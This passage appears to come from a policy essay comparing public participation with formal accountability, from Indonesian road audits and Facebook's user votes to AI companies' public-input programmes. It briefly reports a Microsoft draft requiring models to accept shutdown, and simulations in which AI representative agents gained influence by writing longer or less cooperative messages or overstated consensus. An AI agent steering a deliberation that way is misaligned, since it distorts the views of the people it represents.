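Benjamin Olken's experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages gives the clearest comparison between audits and participation. The villages were about to build roads with public money. Olken told some of them that government auditors would certainly check the project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. In others, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the village meetings at which officials accounted for the spending, and in some of these he added anonymous comment forms. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to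 estimate what they had really cost. The threat of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little effect on the total that went missing. They reduced theft from wages, which villagers could see, but not theft of materials, which takes an engineer to detect.

This was one experiment on roads, and its results may not hold for every public service. But it compared participation with formal oversight in the same setting, which almost no other study in this field does. The audits also relied on publicity, since officials read out the results at a village meeting. The finding about materials applies fairly well to AI, because an applicant can see that a lender rejected her but not how the model used her employment record.

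### Chemical plants and their neighbours

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation collapsed, and its trade associations responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that began in Canada. The American association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Firms pledged to follow codes on pollution, accidents and relations with their neighbours. Many plants set up community advisory panels, where residents met managers about once a month. By the mid-1990s the United States had around 300 of these panels. The company usually picked the first members and paid the costs, and the plant's managers decided what to do with the panel's advice.

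This programme is the closest historical match to an AI company's user panel, since private firms ran it under threat of regulation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, adjusting each plant's emissions for toxicity, size and industry. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to the association's lack of real penalties for members who ignored the codes, which allowed poor performers to join for the sake of the reputation.

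In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The study covered 1988 to 2001, when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. Their companion study found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. The difference may arise because companies bear the losses from their own explosions, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on others. Neither result isolates the effect of the advisory panels, which were only one element of the programme. The association has since made outside certification compulsory, so the figures describe the programme in its early form.

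Responsible Care was meant partly to make stricter regulation seem unnecessary, but regulation came anyway. In 1986, two years before the American programme began, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires plants to report their toxic releases to the public. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 added federal rules on preventing chemical accidents. These laws might have been tougher without the industry's promises, but the pollution studies cannot show that. Experiments on voluntary programmes and public opinion are better suited to the question.

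The 1986 law also made the research possible, because King and Lenox took their emissions data from the public register it created. Without that register, residents on the panels and everyone else would have had to rely on the companies' word about whether Responsible Care was working.

### Porto Alegre's budget

In 1988 the left-wing Workers' Party won the mayoralty of Porto Alegre, a city of over a million people in southern Brazil. The following year it began to let residents set priorities for public works through participatory budgeting, which thousands of cities have since copied in some form. Anyone could come to an assembly in one of sixteen districts, where residents ranked needs such as paving, sewers and housing and elected delegates. A citywide budget council then divided the investment money by a formula that gave more to districts with larger populations and worse services.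 The city published the resulting list of works, and delegates checked on construction.

The mayor convened the process and submitted the budget to the elected city council, which still held the final vote. Some councillors complained that this vote was a formality, because rejecting a plan that thousands of residents had drawn up was politically very hard. The process did shift influence from the council to the mayor and the assemblies. Before 1989, though, councillors had often traded public works for votes, and residents had no published list to compare with what got built.

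A World Bank account reports that the share of Porto Alegre households with water and sewer connections rose from 75 per cent in 1988 to 98 per cent in 1997. Not all of that increase can be credited to the assemblies, because Brazil's 1988 constitution gave cities more revenue and the new government also raised local taxes. Sónia Gonçalves compared cities across Brazil in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014). Those that adopted participatory budgeting spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation, and had lower infant mortality. The governments that adopted it may have differed in other ways, but the pattern makes it harder to dismiss Porto Alegre as a lucky exception.

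The Workers' Party lost the mayoralty in 2004. The new mayor, José Fogaça, had promised to keep participatory budgeting, and the assemblies went on meeting. Teresa Melgar's *A Time of Closure?* (2014) reports that his government gave the process less support and less weight in its decisions, promoted a separate programme of partnerships with businesses and charities, and fell behind schedule on approved works. In 2017 a later mayor, Nelson Marchezan Júnior, suspended the yearly round of assemblies. The city had never fixed the rules of the process in a statute, partly because the Workers' Party and many participants wanted to be free to revise them. Without a statute, residents had little basis for suing when a mayor stopped supporting the process.

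### What separates the cases

In these cases, the amount of power participants held, which Arnstein's ladder measures, is a poor predictor of accountability. Accountability suffered when the emirs and the agricultural colleges had plenty of power, but it improved for about fifteen years in Porto Alegre, where residents had no legal power over the budget.

It is better to divide these cases by whether people outside the process could still see who had made a decision and do something about it. Under indirect rule they could do neither, because the chief gave the Resident's orders as his own and his subjects could not remove either man. At the TVA, voters kept their formal powers but could not see the bargain with the colleges. In Porto Alegre, the mayor's name was on the budget, the list of works was public, and voters could and eventually did choose another party. The people who had gained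 most from the assemblies then had to live with that choice, which is a real drawback of leaving the final decision to an election.

The distinction is less clear for Responsible Care. Outsiders could check the companies, but only because of a law that was independent of the programme. Six well-known cases, several famous because they went wrong, cannot show how often participation displaces accountability. They do suggest looking for it where a process represents the public to a decision-maker whom the public cannot hold to account.

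Lawyers at Mobilization for Youth, an anti-poverty agency in Manhattan that received community action money, helped bring a case for New Yorkers whose welfare payments had stopped without a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. By then Congress had already curbed the community action agencies, but recipients could still sue a welfare office that skipped the hearing, and win.

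## What happened when Facebook let its users vote on its rules?

Between 2009 and 2012 Facebook let its users vote on its terms of use and its privacy policy, and promised to follow the result if enough of them took part. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos wrote in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that they knew of no other attempt on this scale to give an online population a say over a company's data policy. In the same years the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Facebook over what it told users about their data. We can therefore compare fairly directly what a vote offered by the company achieved with what regulation achieved.

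### A backlash and a promise

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service without announcing it. Consumerist, a consumer website, reported that the new terms gave the company control of people's photos and videos even after they had closed their accounts. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, defended the change. Then the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, threatened to complain to the FTC, and Facebook restored the old terms, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009). According to EPIC's *Facebook Announces Governing Principles, Statement of Rights and Responsibilities* (2009), Facebook backed down just before EPIC's complaint. The company therefore faced the threat of regulation before it offered anyone a vote.

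On 26 February the company announced that users would help to govern the site. It published two drafts, a set of principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities that would replace the terms of service, and asked users to comment and then vote on them. In response to the main complaint, the drafts ended Facebook's permission to use someone's content when that person deleted it or closed the account. Later changes to the Statement would also go to a vote if they reached a threshold of 7,000 comments. A vote would bind the company only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part (Facebook, 2009). The process did not cover decisions about when and how to launch products.

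Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009), in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, called the plan "democracy theatre", by analogy with security measures that reassure people without protecting them. The Cambridge computer scientists examined the draft for loopholes. Facebook would choose the options on the ballot and decide how prominently to advertise the vote. It would also define an "active" user, which would determine how many votes made up the required 30 per cent. It could propose the same change repeatedly until users got tired of voting. The researchers saw no justification for the 30 per cent figure and thought it was probably unrealistic.

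### Three votes

| Vote | On the ballot | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | The new principles and Statement | 0.32% | About 74% in favour | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Changes to the data and privacy rules | About 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | An end to voting, and other changes | About 0.07% | 88% against | Adopted them |

The first vote needed about 60 million participants and got just over 600,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* reported that Facebook waived the threshold and treated the result as valid. The newspaper estimated that it took an hour of reading to work out what the vote was about, because the old and new documents were so alike. Facebook's general counsel said he hoped for a better turnout next time and that the company would consider lowering the threshold.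 According to Kobie, in *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, he said the company would lower it. The threshold was still 30 per cent three years later.

Users forced the second vote. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, ran a campaign that gave people a text to paste into the comments, and the comments passed the 7,000 needed to force a vote. By then the site had nearly a billion users, so the quorum had grown to almost 300 million. The day before the polls closed, Schaeffer (2012) wrote in *Your Voice–Your Vote?* that "Facebook has designed this outcome" and complained that it had notified only the people who had "liked" its governance page, about 2 million.

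That November the company proposed to stop holding votes. Its communications chief, Elliot Schrage, argued that the 7,000-comment rule had encouraged a flood of poor comments that did not represent users in general. The June vote had also shown that a turnout of 30 per cent among a billion people was out of reach, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). Facebook put the proposal to a final vote under the old rules, as part of a package that users had to accept or reject as a whole. The package would also let Facebook combine users' data with data from Instagram, the photo-sharing service it had just bought, and would change the controls on who could message them.

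Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 (88 per cent) wanted to keep the existing policies. Turnout was about 0.07 per cent of roughly a billion users, and a binding result required some 300 million votes. Engelmann and colleagues, using a count of 1.06 billion active users, put the shortfall at 317,331,128 votes. Schrage noted in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the result was therefore advisory. The new policies took effect the day after voting closed. He said that users' comments, "along with discussions with our global regulators", had led to some clarifications about privacy controls and data sharing.

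### Could anyone have met the quorum?

By the end, Facebook and its critics more or less agreed that the required turnout was impossible to reach. The highest turnout in the three votes was about a hundredth of the requirement. The critics thought Facebook should lower the quorum, but the company concluded that it should abolish the vote.

A quorum of this kind also distorts the vote. Supporters of the company's proposal could help it most by not voting, while opponents needed hundreds of millions of people to vote, including many who disagreed with them. Facebook had waived the rule in 2009, when the vote went its way, so the threshold only mattered when users voted against the company.

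Facebook may have chosen the 30 per cent turnout threshold to avoid losing a vote, or it may have overestimated how much people care about terms of service. Either way, it had better means of raising turnout than almost any government has. Engelmann and colleagues point to an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 congressional elections, in which messages on the site measurably increased voting. The company did not use similar "I voted" messages for its own ballots. Schrage said it had made substantial efforts to tell people about the December vote through emails and news feeds. Some users reported finding the notice in a spam folder after the polls had closed.

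The company's complaint about quality also had some merit. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found many copies of the same pasted declarations, some from people who wrongly believed that Facebook owned their photos and that posting a legal notice would stop it. The 589,141 people were also only about 0.06 per cent of a billion users. Even the poorly attended Los Angeles elections for anti-poverty boards drew about ten times the turnout of Facebook's last vote. With a much lower quorum, a well-organised campaign could have set the rules for everyone else. However, Facebook responded by taking the decision back for itself, which its billion users had not authorised either.

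### The regulator's order

In November 2011, while the voting system was still running, the FTC charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. The FTC finalised its settlement with Facebook in August 2012, after a public comment period. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and pay for an independent audit of it every two years. Each violation could cost the company up to $16,000, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012). The order did not depend on voter turnout, and Facebook couldn't end it by announcing a new policy.

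The order did a poor job of preventing violations. At the time, an app could collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy settings page four months after the order became final, around the time of the last user vote. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would end the practice, but it let existing apps continue for another year, and according to the FTC some sharing went on until at least June 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on as many as 87 million users through one such app. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after the press had reported the scandal.

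The auditor hadn't stopped the violations either. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, pointed out that PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's compliance throughout that period. Chopra was one of two commissioners who voted against the July 2019 settlement, under which Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. He thought the penalty was less than the company had probably gained by breaking the order, and he objected that the settlement gave Facebook's executives immunity and left its advertising business unchanged.

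The FTC could fine Facebook only because the company had breached the agency's 2012 order. The FTC Act does not allow fines for a first deceptive practice, as TechFreedom's *Facebook Just Bought a $5 Billion Moat Around Its Business Model* explains. The settlement also brought a new 20-year order that requires an independent privacy committee on the board. Zuckerberg must certify the company's compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.

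Enforcement of the new order has been slow too. In 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of breaching the order and tried to add restrictions on its use of minors' data. Meta went to court to block the changes. An appeals court revived its challenge in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025), and in November 2026 Meta's lawyers were still arguing that the agency had no power to reopen the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

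New Mexico has since gone further than the FTC. In September 2026 a jury there found that Facebook had broken the state's unfair practices law 43 million times in connection with the Cambridge Analytica affair. The next month, a judge set the penalty at $25 billion (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Meta says it expects to win on appeal, so it may never pay that sum.

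None of this shows that the votes would have protected users better. The December 2012 ballot did not cover apps that collected friends' data, so even a binding "no" would not have changed that practice. The clearest difference between the two constraints was the consequence of disregarding them. Facebook's rules allowed it to override 589,141 voters, and it received some bad press for doing so, whereas it paid $5 billion for breaching the FTC's order. That penalty came nearly seven years after the order. The comparison supports the claim that public regulation has a force that an invited vote lacks, but it gives little reason to think that a single under-supervised order is enough.

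### The Oversight Board and Community Notes

Meta never brought the votes back, though it has since convened Community Forums where members of the public discuss its AI. Its most ambitious attempt to bind itself is the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The Board represents users only loosely, since its members are appointed lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, and Meta funds it through a trust. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. This commitment is firmer than the one Meta made to the votes because it doesn't depend on a quorum. But on general policy, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta can reject.

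In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on Community Notes instead. It did not consult its Oversight Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. Later that year Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out if it took the programme abroad. The Board answered in March 2026 that Community Notes could improve debate but were risky in repressive states, in conflicts and around some elections. It gave no view on whether Meta should expand the programme at all, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

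Under Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections or context for posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A note appears only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Contributors therefore decide whether a note appears, but they cannot make Meta take a post down or show it to fewer people. Mündges (2026) explains in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that a "false" rating from a fact-checker reduced a post's reach under the old programme, but a note does not. Meta also wrote the rating system and can change or close it.

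By September 2026, Meta reported that Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 published notes, and that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections, or about 210 a day. Meta reports an average of 240 a day. About a quarter of the notes he collected concerned US politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to bar fact-checkers from flagging.

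Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day as it did with fact-checkers, but they are mostly different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3 per cent of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, which has a similar but older programme, the figure was 20.5 per cent. Scale is another weakness. In the European Union, where fact-checking continues, Meta put fact-check labels on more than 49 million pieces of content in 2025. Mündges attributes the gap in scale mainly to software that copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicates of a post, whereas each duplicate needs its own note.

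Community Notes replaced another private arrangement that Meta had chosen, not a regulation, because no US law had required Meta to hire fact-checkers. The Board said in March that Meta had promised to publish as much data about Community Notes as X does, including the notes that never appeared, but the Board has no power to enforce that promise. By November Meta was publishing only a page of about forty recent notes, and Mantzarlis had to build his collection from a data feed behind that page.

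## How much do AI companies' public-input programmes let the public decide?

In a public-input programme, a company asks members of the public how its AI should behave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have each started at least one since 2023. Employees decided what to do with the opinions they collected, and none of the programmes came with a promise to follow them. Facebook, by contrast, once promised to follow its users' votes if turnout was high enough.

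AI labs began with little experience of public participation. For *Going public*, Lara Groves and colleagues held twelve interviews with industry practitioners and other experts, who generally thought participation would make AI better for society. But they said that it was expensive and that companies had no incentive to be open about it. Some worried about exploiting the people they invited. It was also hard to know whom to ask about a general-purpose model that had no particular setting or users. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a review of 80 projects by Delgado, Yang and colleagues, found mostly consultation, on a scale that went up to letting people own the system. Both studies date from 2023, before most of the company programmes had reported any results, so they show only where the field started.

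### OpenAI's first experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design a democratic process for setting an AI system's rules. Each team had to try its process on at least 500 people and report by October. Teams could choose from a list of questions, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice, or whom an image generator should draw when someone asks for "a CEO". According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the results would not bind the company, at least for now, and the answers to these questions mattered less to it than progress in designing the process. The grants covered only how models behave, because OpenAI could easily test changes in that area. The company acknowledged that the public might also have a say on matters such as AI's economic impact and who shares in its benefits.

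Nearly 1,000 teams applied to OpenAI's grant programme, and ten won. According to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the winners found that opinions often changed, sometimes from day to day, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team produced chatbot guidelines that over 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But each of its sessions also included a few people who thought it wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and a majority vote overruled them.

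OpenAI reported no product changes as a result of the grants, but it formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. Pilots with about 1,000 people then informed some of the changes announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The Model Spec is OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

### The collective alignment study

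The team's main study, published in August 2025, was OpenAI's first attempt to go all the way from people's preferences to changes in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains the method in enough detail to show who decided what.

| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing the questions | OpenAI selected made-up user prompts on which people might reasonably disagree | OpenAI |
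| 2. Writing the answers | For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers to reflect different opinions and took a fourth from its GPT-4o model | OpenAI and its models |
| 3. Ranking the answers | About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked the four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, gave reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer | Participants |
| 4. Comparing them with the rules | A reasoning model ranked the same answers by its reading of the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time | A model |
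| 5. Drafting changes | A researcher or a reasoning model looked at the largest disagreements and proposed new wording | OpenAI or a model |
| 6. Testing the drafts | A model checked whether a draft fitted participants' written reasons, or whether it brought the two rankings closer together | A model |
| 7. Reviewing the drafts | OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest | OpenAI |

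Participants decided only the third step. They did not read the Model Spec as part of the study, and nobody showed them the proposed changes.

The 80 per cent agreement is weaker evidence of public approval than it appears. Participants agreed with a model's interpretation of the rules, and OpenAI points out that a vague rule could produce different rankings depending on which model applies it. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured popular answers whatever the Model Spec required. The figure is also an average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

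OpenAI's response to those disagreements shows how much influence participants had. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's digest of the study, reproduces some of the decisions. One adopted change clarified an existing permission on political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new one allows political content for a broad audience, explicitly regardless of topic, politician or party. The new wording appeared in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025).

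OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed this until it had better safeguards, and the October version still barred erotica outside contexts such as art, science and news.

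OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the political request. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so someone who liked a persuasive letter was not prompted to consider the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. OpenAI lists this among the study's limits and also notes that people judged erotica without weighing children's safety. OpenAI's staff weighed these considerations on the participants' behalf. A better process would have presented them to the participants and asked for their judgments again.

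OpenAI also ranks the rules in the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can change by instructing the model. In the collective alignment study, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule ranked. The public therefore has most influence over settings that people can already change for themselves. That influence has some value, since many users never change the defaults, but someone who objects to a hard rule can't override it and has less chance of getting it changed.

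OpenAI is also concerned that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts hard to interpret. It acknowledges that participants never confirmed that the final proposals matched what they meant, and that it recruited only people who could read English. OpenAI could fix most of this by using more human reviewers and going back to the participants. However, the critics' objection about authority would remain, because the company could still reject any proposal at the last step on grounds it chooses itself.

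### What OpenAI did next

In January 2026 OpenAI published a dataset built from the criteria that the same participants had written and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, merged and selected using a language model and human review.

One example shows how much can depend on that selection. A parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. According to the short list, the answer should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would think an answer can't do both, but the researchers gave GPT-5 credit for doing so.

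To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to some of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, and were right in about three in four comparisons.

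The researchers compared OpenAI's models using the criteria, which they presented as a tool for diagnosis and debate. They did not commit OpenAI to meeting the criteria, and a note under each example says that the criteria reflect the participants' views, not the company's.

OpenAI still decides internally how to change the Model Spec. In March 2026 it explained that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Changes regularly come from public feedback, problems noticed by staff, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders criticise them, whereas before 2024 they had no such document.

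### Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Anthropic gave participants more control over the agenda. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 short statements on a website called Polis and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's statements. Anthropic then removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, rewrote the rest as principles, and found that about half of the ideas overlapped with its own constitution.

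Anthropic trained a research model on the public's version. The model showed less bias than a comparison model in a test of social stereotypes and did about as well at language and maths. The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's principles, on respecting the needs of people with disabilities, to train a model it released. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff drafted.

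Meta has put more effort into discussion. It ran its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which recruits a roughly representative group, gives them balanced briefing material and has them question experts between small-group discussions. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. These conclusions suited Meta, which was launching chatbots with personalities at the time, so the forum did not test whether the company would follow advice it disliked.

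In 2025 the Stanford lab announced an industry-wide forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to choose flattering questions. But it might let a company leave awkward recommendations to its competitors, since the advice is addressed to all of them and none has to act first.

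In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models and invited comments (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than break the rules to finish it.

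People who comment on Microsoft's draft can read the actual rules, unlike OpenAI's participants. But anyone can comment, so companies and campaigners with time to spare will probably comment more than the average user. The process looks much like the CFPB's consultation on its lending rules, but without the legal duties or the prospect of court review.

### How the programmes compare

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale called the Democracy Levels to measure how much power an organisation has handed over. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the software. Their running example is a company's rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people:

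- **Level 0:** The company writes the rules alone.
- **Level 1:** The company asks a representative group for recommendations when it wants them and interprets them as it likes.
- **Level 2:** The group writes the rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria that it fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** The group's rules bind the company, as long as they are feasible and within the agreed topic.
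- **Level 4:** Binding processes also start automatically under set conditions, for instance whenever the company is about to release a new model.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances.

Ovadya and colleagues graded the Anthropic and Meta programmes in the table below. The other three grades apply their definitions to OpenAI and Microsoft.

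| Programme | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants (2023) | 0 | They tested methods and did not inform a particular decision |
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | 1, arguably | Anthropic chose how to edit the principles and which to use |
| Meta's Community Forums (from 2023) | 1 | The results inform Meta's policies and products |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study (2025) | 1 | It led to some changes, but OpenAI could reject any of them |
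| Microsoft's draft code (2026) | 0 | Anyone may comment, but no representative group decides on recommendations |
| For comparison: Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | 4 | Its rulings regularly bind Meta |
| For comparison: Meta's Oversight Board, on general policy | 1 | Meta may reject its advice |

No AI programme in the table is above level 1. Meta has given binding power only to the Oversight Board, which is not representative, and has asked representative forums only for advice.

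Moving from level 1 to level 2 is a smaller step than it may seem, because a company at level 2 can still reject the public's input. Ovadya and colleagues think Anthropic would have reached level 2 if it had stated beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject them. Outsiders could then have checked whether it kept to those grounds.

A process can also reach a high level on the scale and be worth very little. Facebook's votes might have earned a 4, since users' comments could trigger them and a high enough turnout made them binding. To catch such cases, the scale comes with separate questions about quality, including whether a process can withstand low turnout and manipulation. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels with a process that fails these tests, since it could commit an organisation to a badly made decision.

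The subject of the decision matters as much as the level. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for giving up power where a decision seriously affects other people who can't easily avoid the effects. One of their examples is the safety standard a model must meet before release. None of the AI programmes in the table put that decision to the public. They covered how a model should behave and took for granted that the company would build and release one.

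Two of the fourteen authors worked at Meta, and the lead author, Aviv Ovadya, had also advised on OpenAI's grants. Even so, they did not grade either company's approach favourably. Using Arnstein's ladder instead would give much the same result, with most of the programmes on the consultation rung.

### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

One obstacle to more ambitious programmes is the time deliberation takes. Few people will give up a weekend for every rule in a long document. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible solution, in which an AI agent interviews each person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. All eight researchers list Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

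They recruited 746 people to match the US population in age, gender, race and politics. The participants' task was to divide a budget among four priorities in some area of AI safety. On privacy, for example, the money could go towards limits on government surveillance or consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three methods in random order:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
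- With a representative, an agent interviewed the participant and took part in the debate instead.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

People preferred to speak for themselves. They rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers report that the representative closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a longer questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, the representative closed a little over half of the gap. People rated the representative almost as highly as direct discussion on fairness, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

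No participant in the experiment debated with another person. When asked to compare an agent with a discussion among people, participants were evenly divided.

The main weakness appeared in simulations that Anthis and colleagues ran beforehand. In almost 6,000 debates about budgets, agents had more influence on the result if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later also did better, as did those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large did worse. In an election, a voter who writes better doesn't get a bigger vote. The human participants also preferred less cooperative representatives, so people would have good reason to make their agents as stubborn as possible. One participant complained that the agent had been "steamrolled", and four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

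Agents may also agree too easily. The researchers first asked agents representing simulated citizens to write a policy on swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 attempts, the agents agreed at the earliest point the rules allowed, so the researchers switched to budgets, which force a choice. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found the same tendency in a comparison with human groups.

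A South Korean case shows how this could change a real decision. In 2017 a citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) repeated the exercise with agents based on survey records from the real poll. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57 to 59 per cent, and the panel recommended finishing the reactors. Support among one model's agents fell from 47 to 44 per cent during their debate, and among another's from about 70 to 45, so both simulated panels would have opposed finishing them.

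Those agents worked from old survey answers, but the agents in the DeepMind experiment had interviewed the people they represented. An agent may be able to report what someone thinks now, and most participants agreed that theirs had done so accurately. It is much harder to predict what that person would think after hearing the other side, which is what deliberation is meant to find out.

Anthis and colleagues recommend that agents supplement rather than replace human participation. They see particular promise in decisions that depend on confidential information, which a company could show to agents but not to the public. This seems the least attractive use of the method, because the person represented could not check what the agent learned or why it gave way, and would have to take the company's word that the debate was fair.

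### Would a legislature set these rules anyway?

The best defence of the programmes is that they deal with choices no legislature would want to make. In its call for grant applications, OpenAI argued that AI needs more detailed and adaptable rules than the law provides. Its examples included when a chatbot should criticise a public figure and how it should present disputed views. A parliament would settle such questions slowly and probably badly, and in some countries it would violate freedom of speech by trying. Somebody has to choose the defaults, and a company that first asks 1,000 people is likely to make fewer parochial choices than one that asks only its staff.

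OpenAI also said that the work was preliminary and described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation of AI by governments".

The defence holds for most of what these programmes covered, such as a chatbot's tone or whether it remembers a conversation. It is weaker for the two requests that OpenAI turned down or put off, because elected lawmakers legislate on political targeting and sexual content. Since October 2025 an EU regulation has restricted the use of personal data to target political advertising online. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their users' ages. Neither law settles what a chatbot may write.

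The argument that this is early research also gets weaker with time. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the first experiments were not binding "at least for now". More than three years later, none of the four companies has agreed to be bound by a public-input programme on AI, or even to set its grounds for a veto in advance. Some caution is reasonable, because opinions shift easily and the samples are small. But a company could try a level 2 process on a single minor default, where a bad result would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

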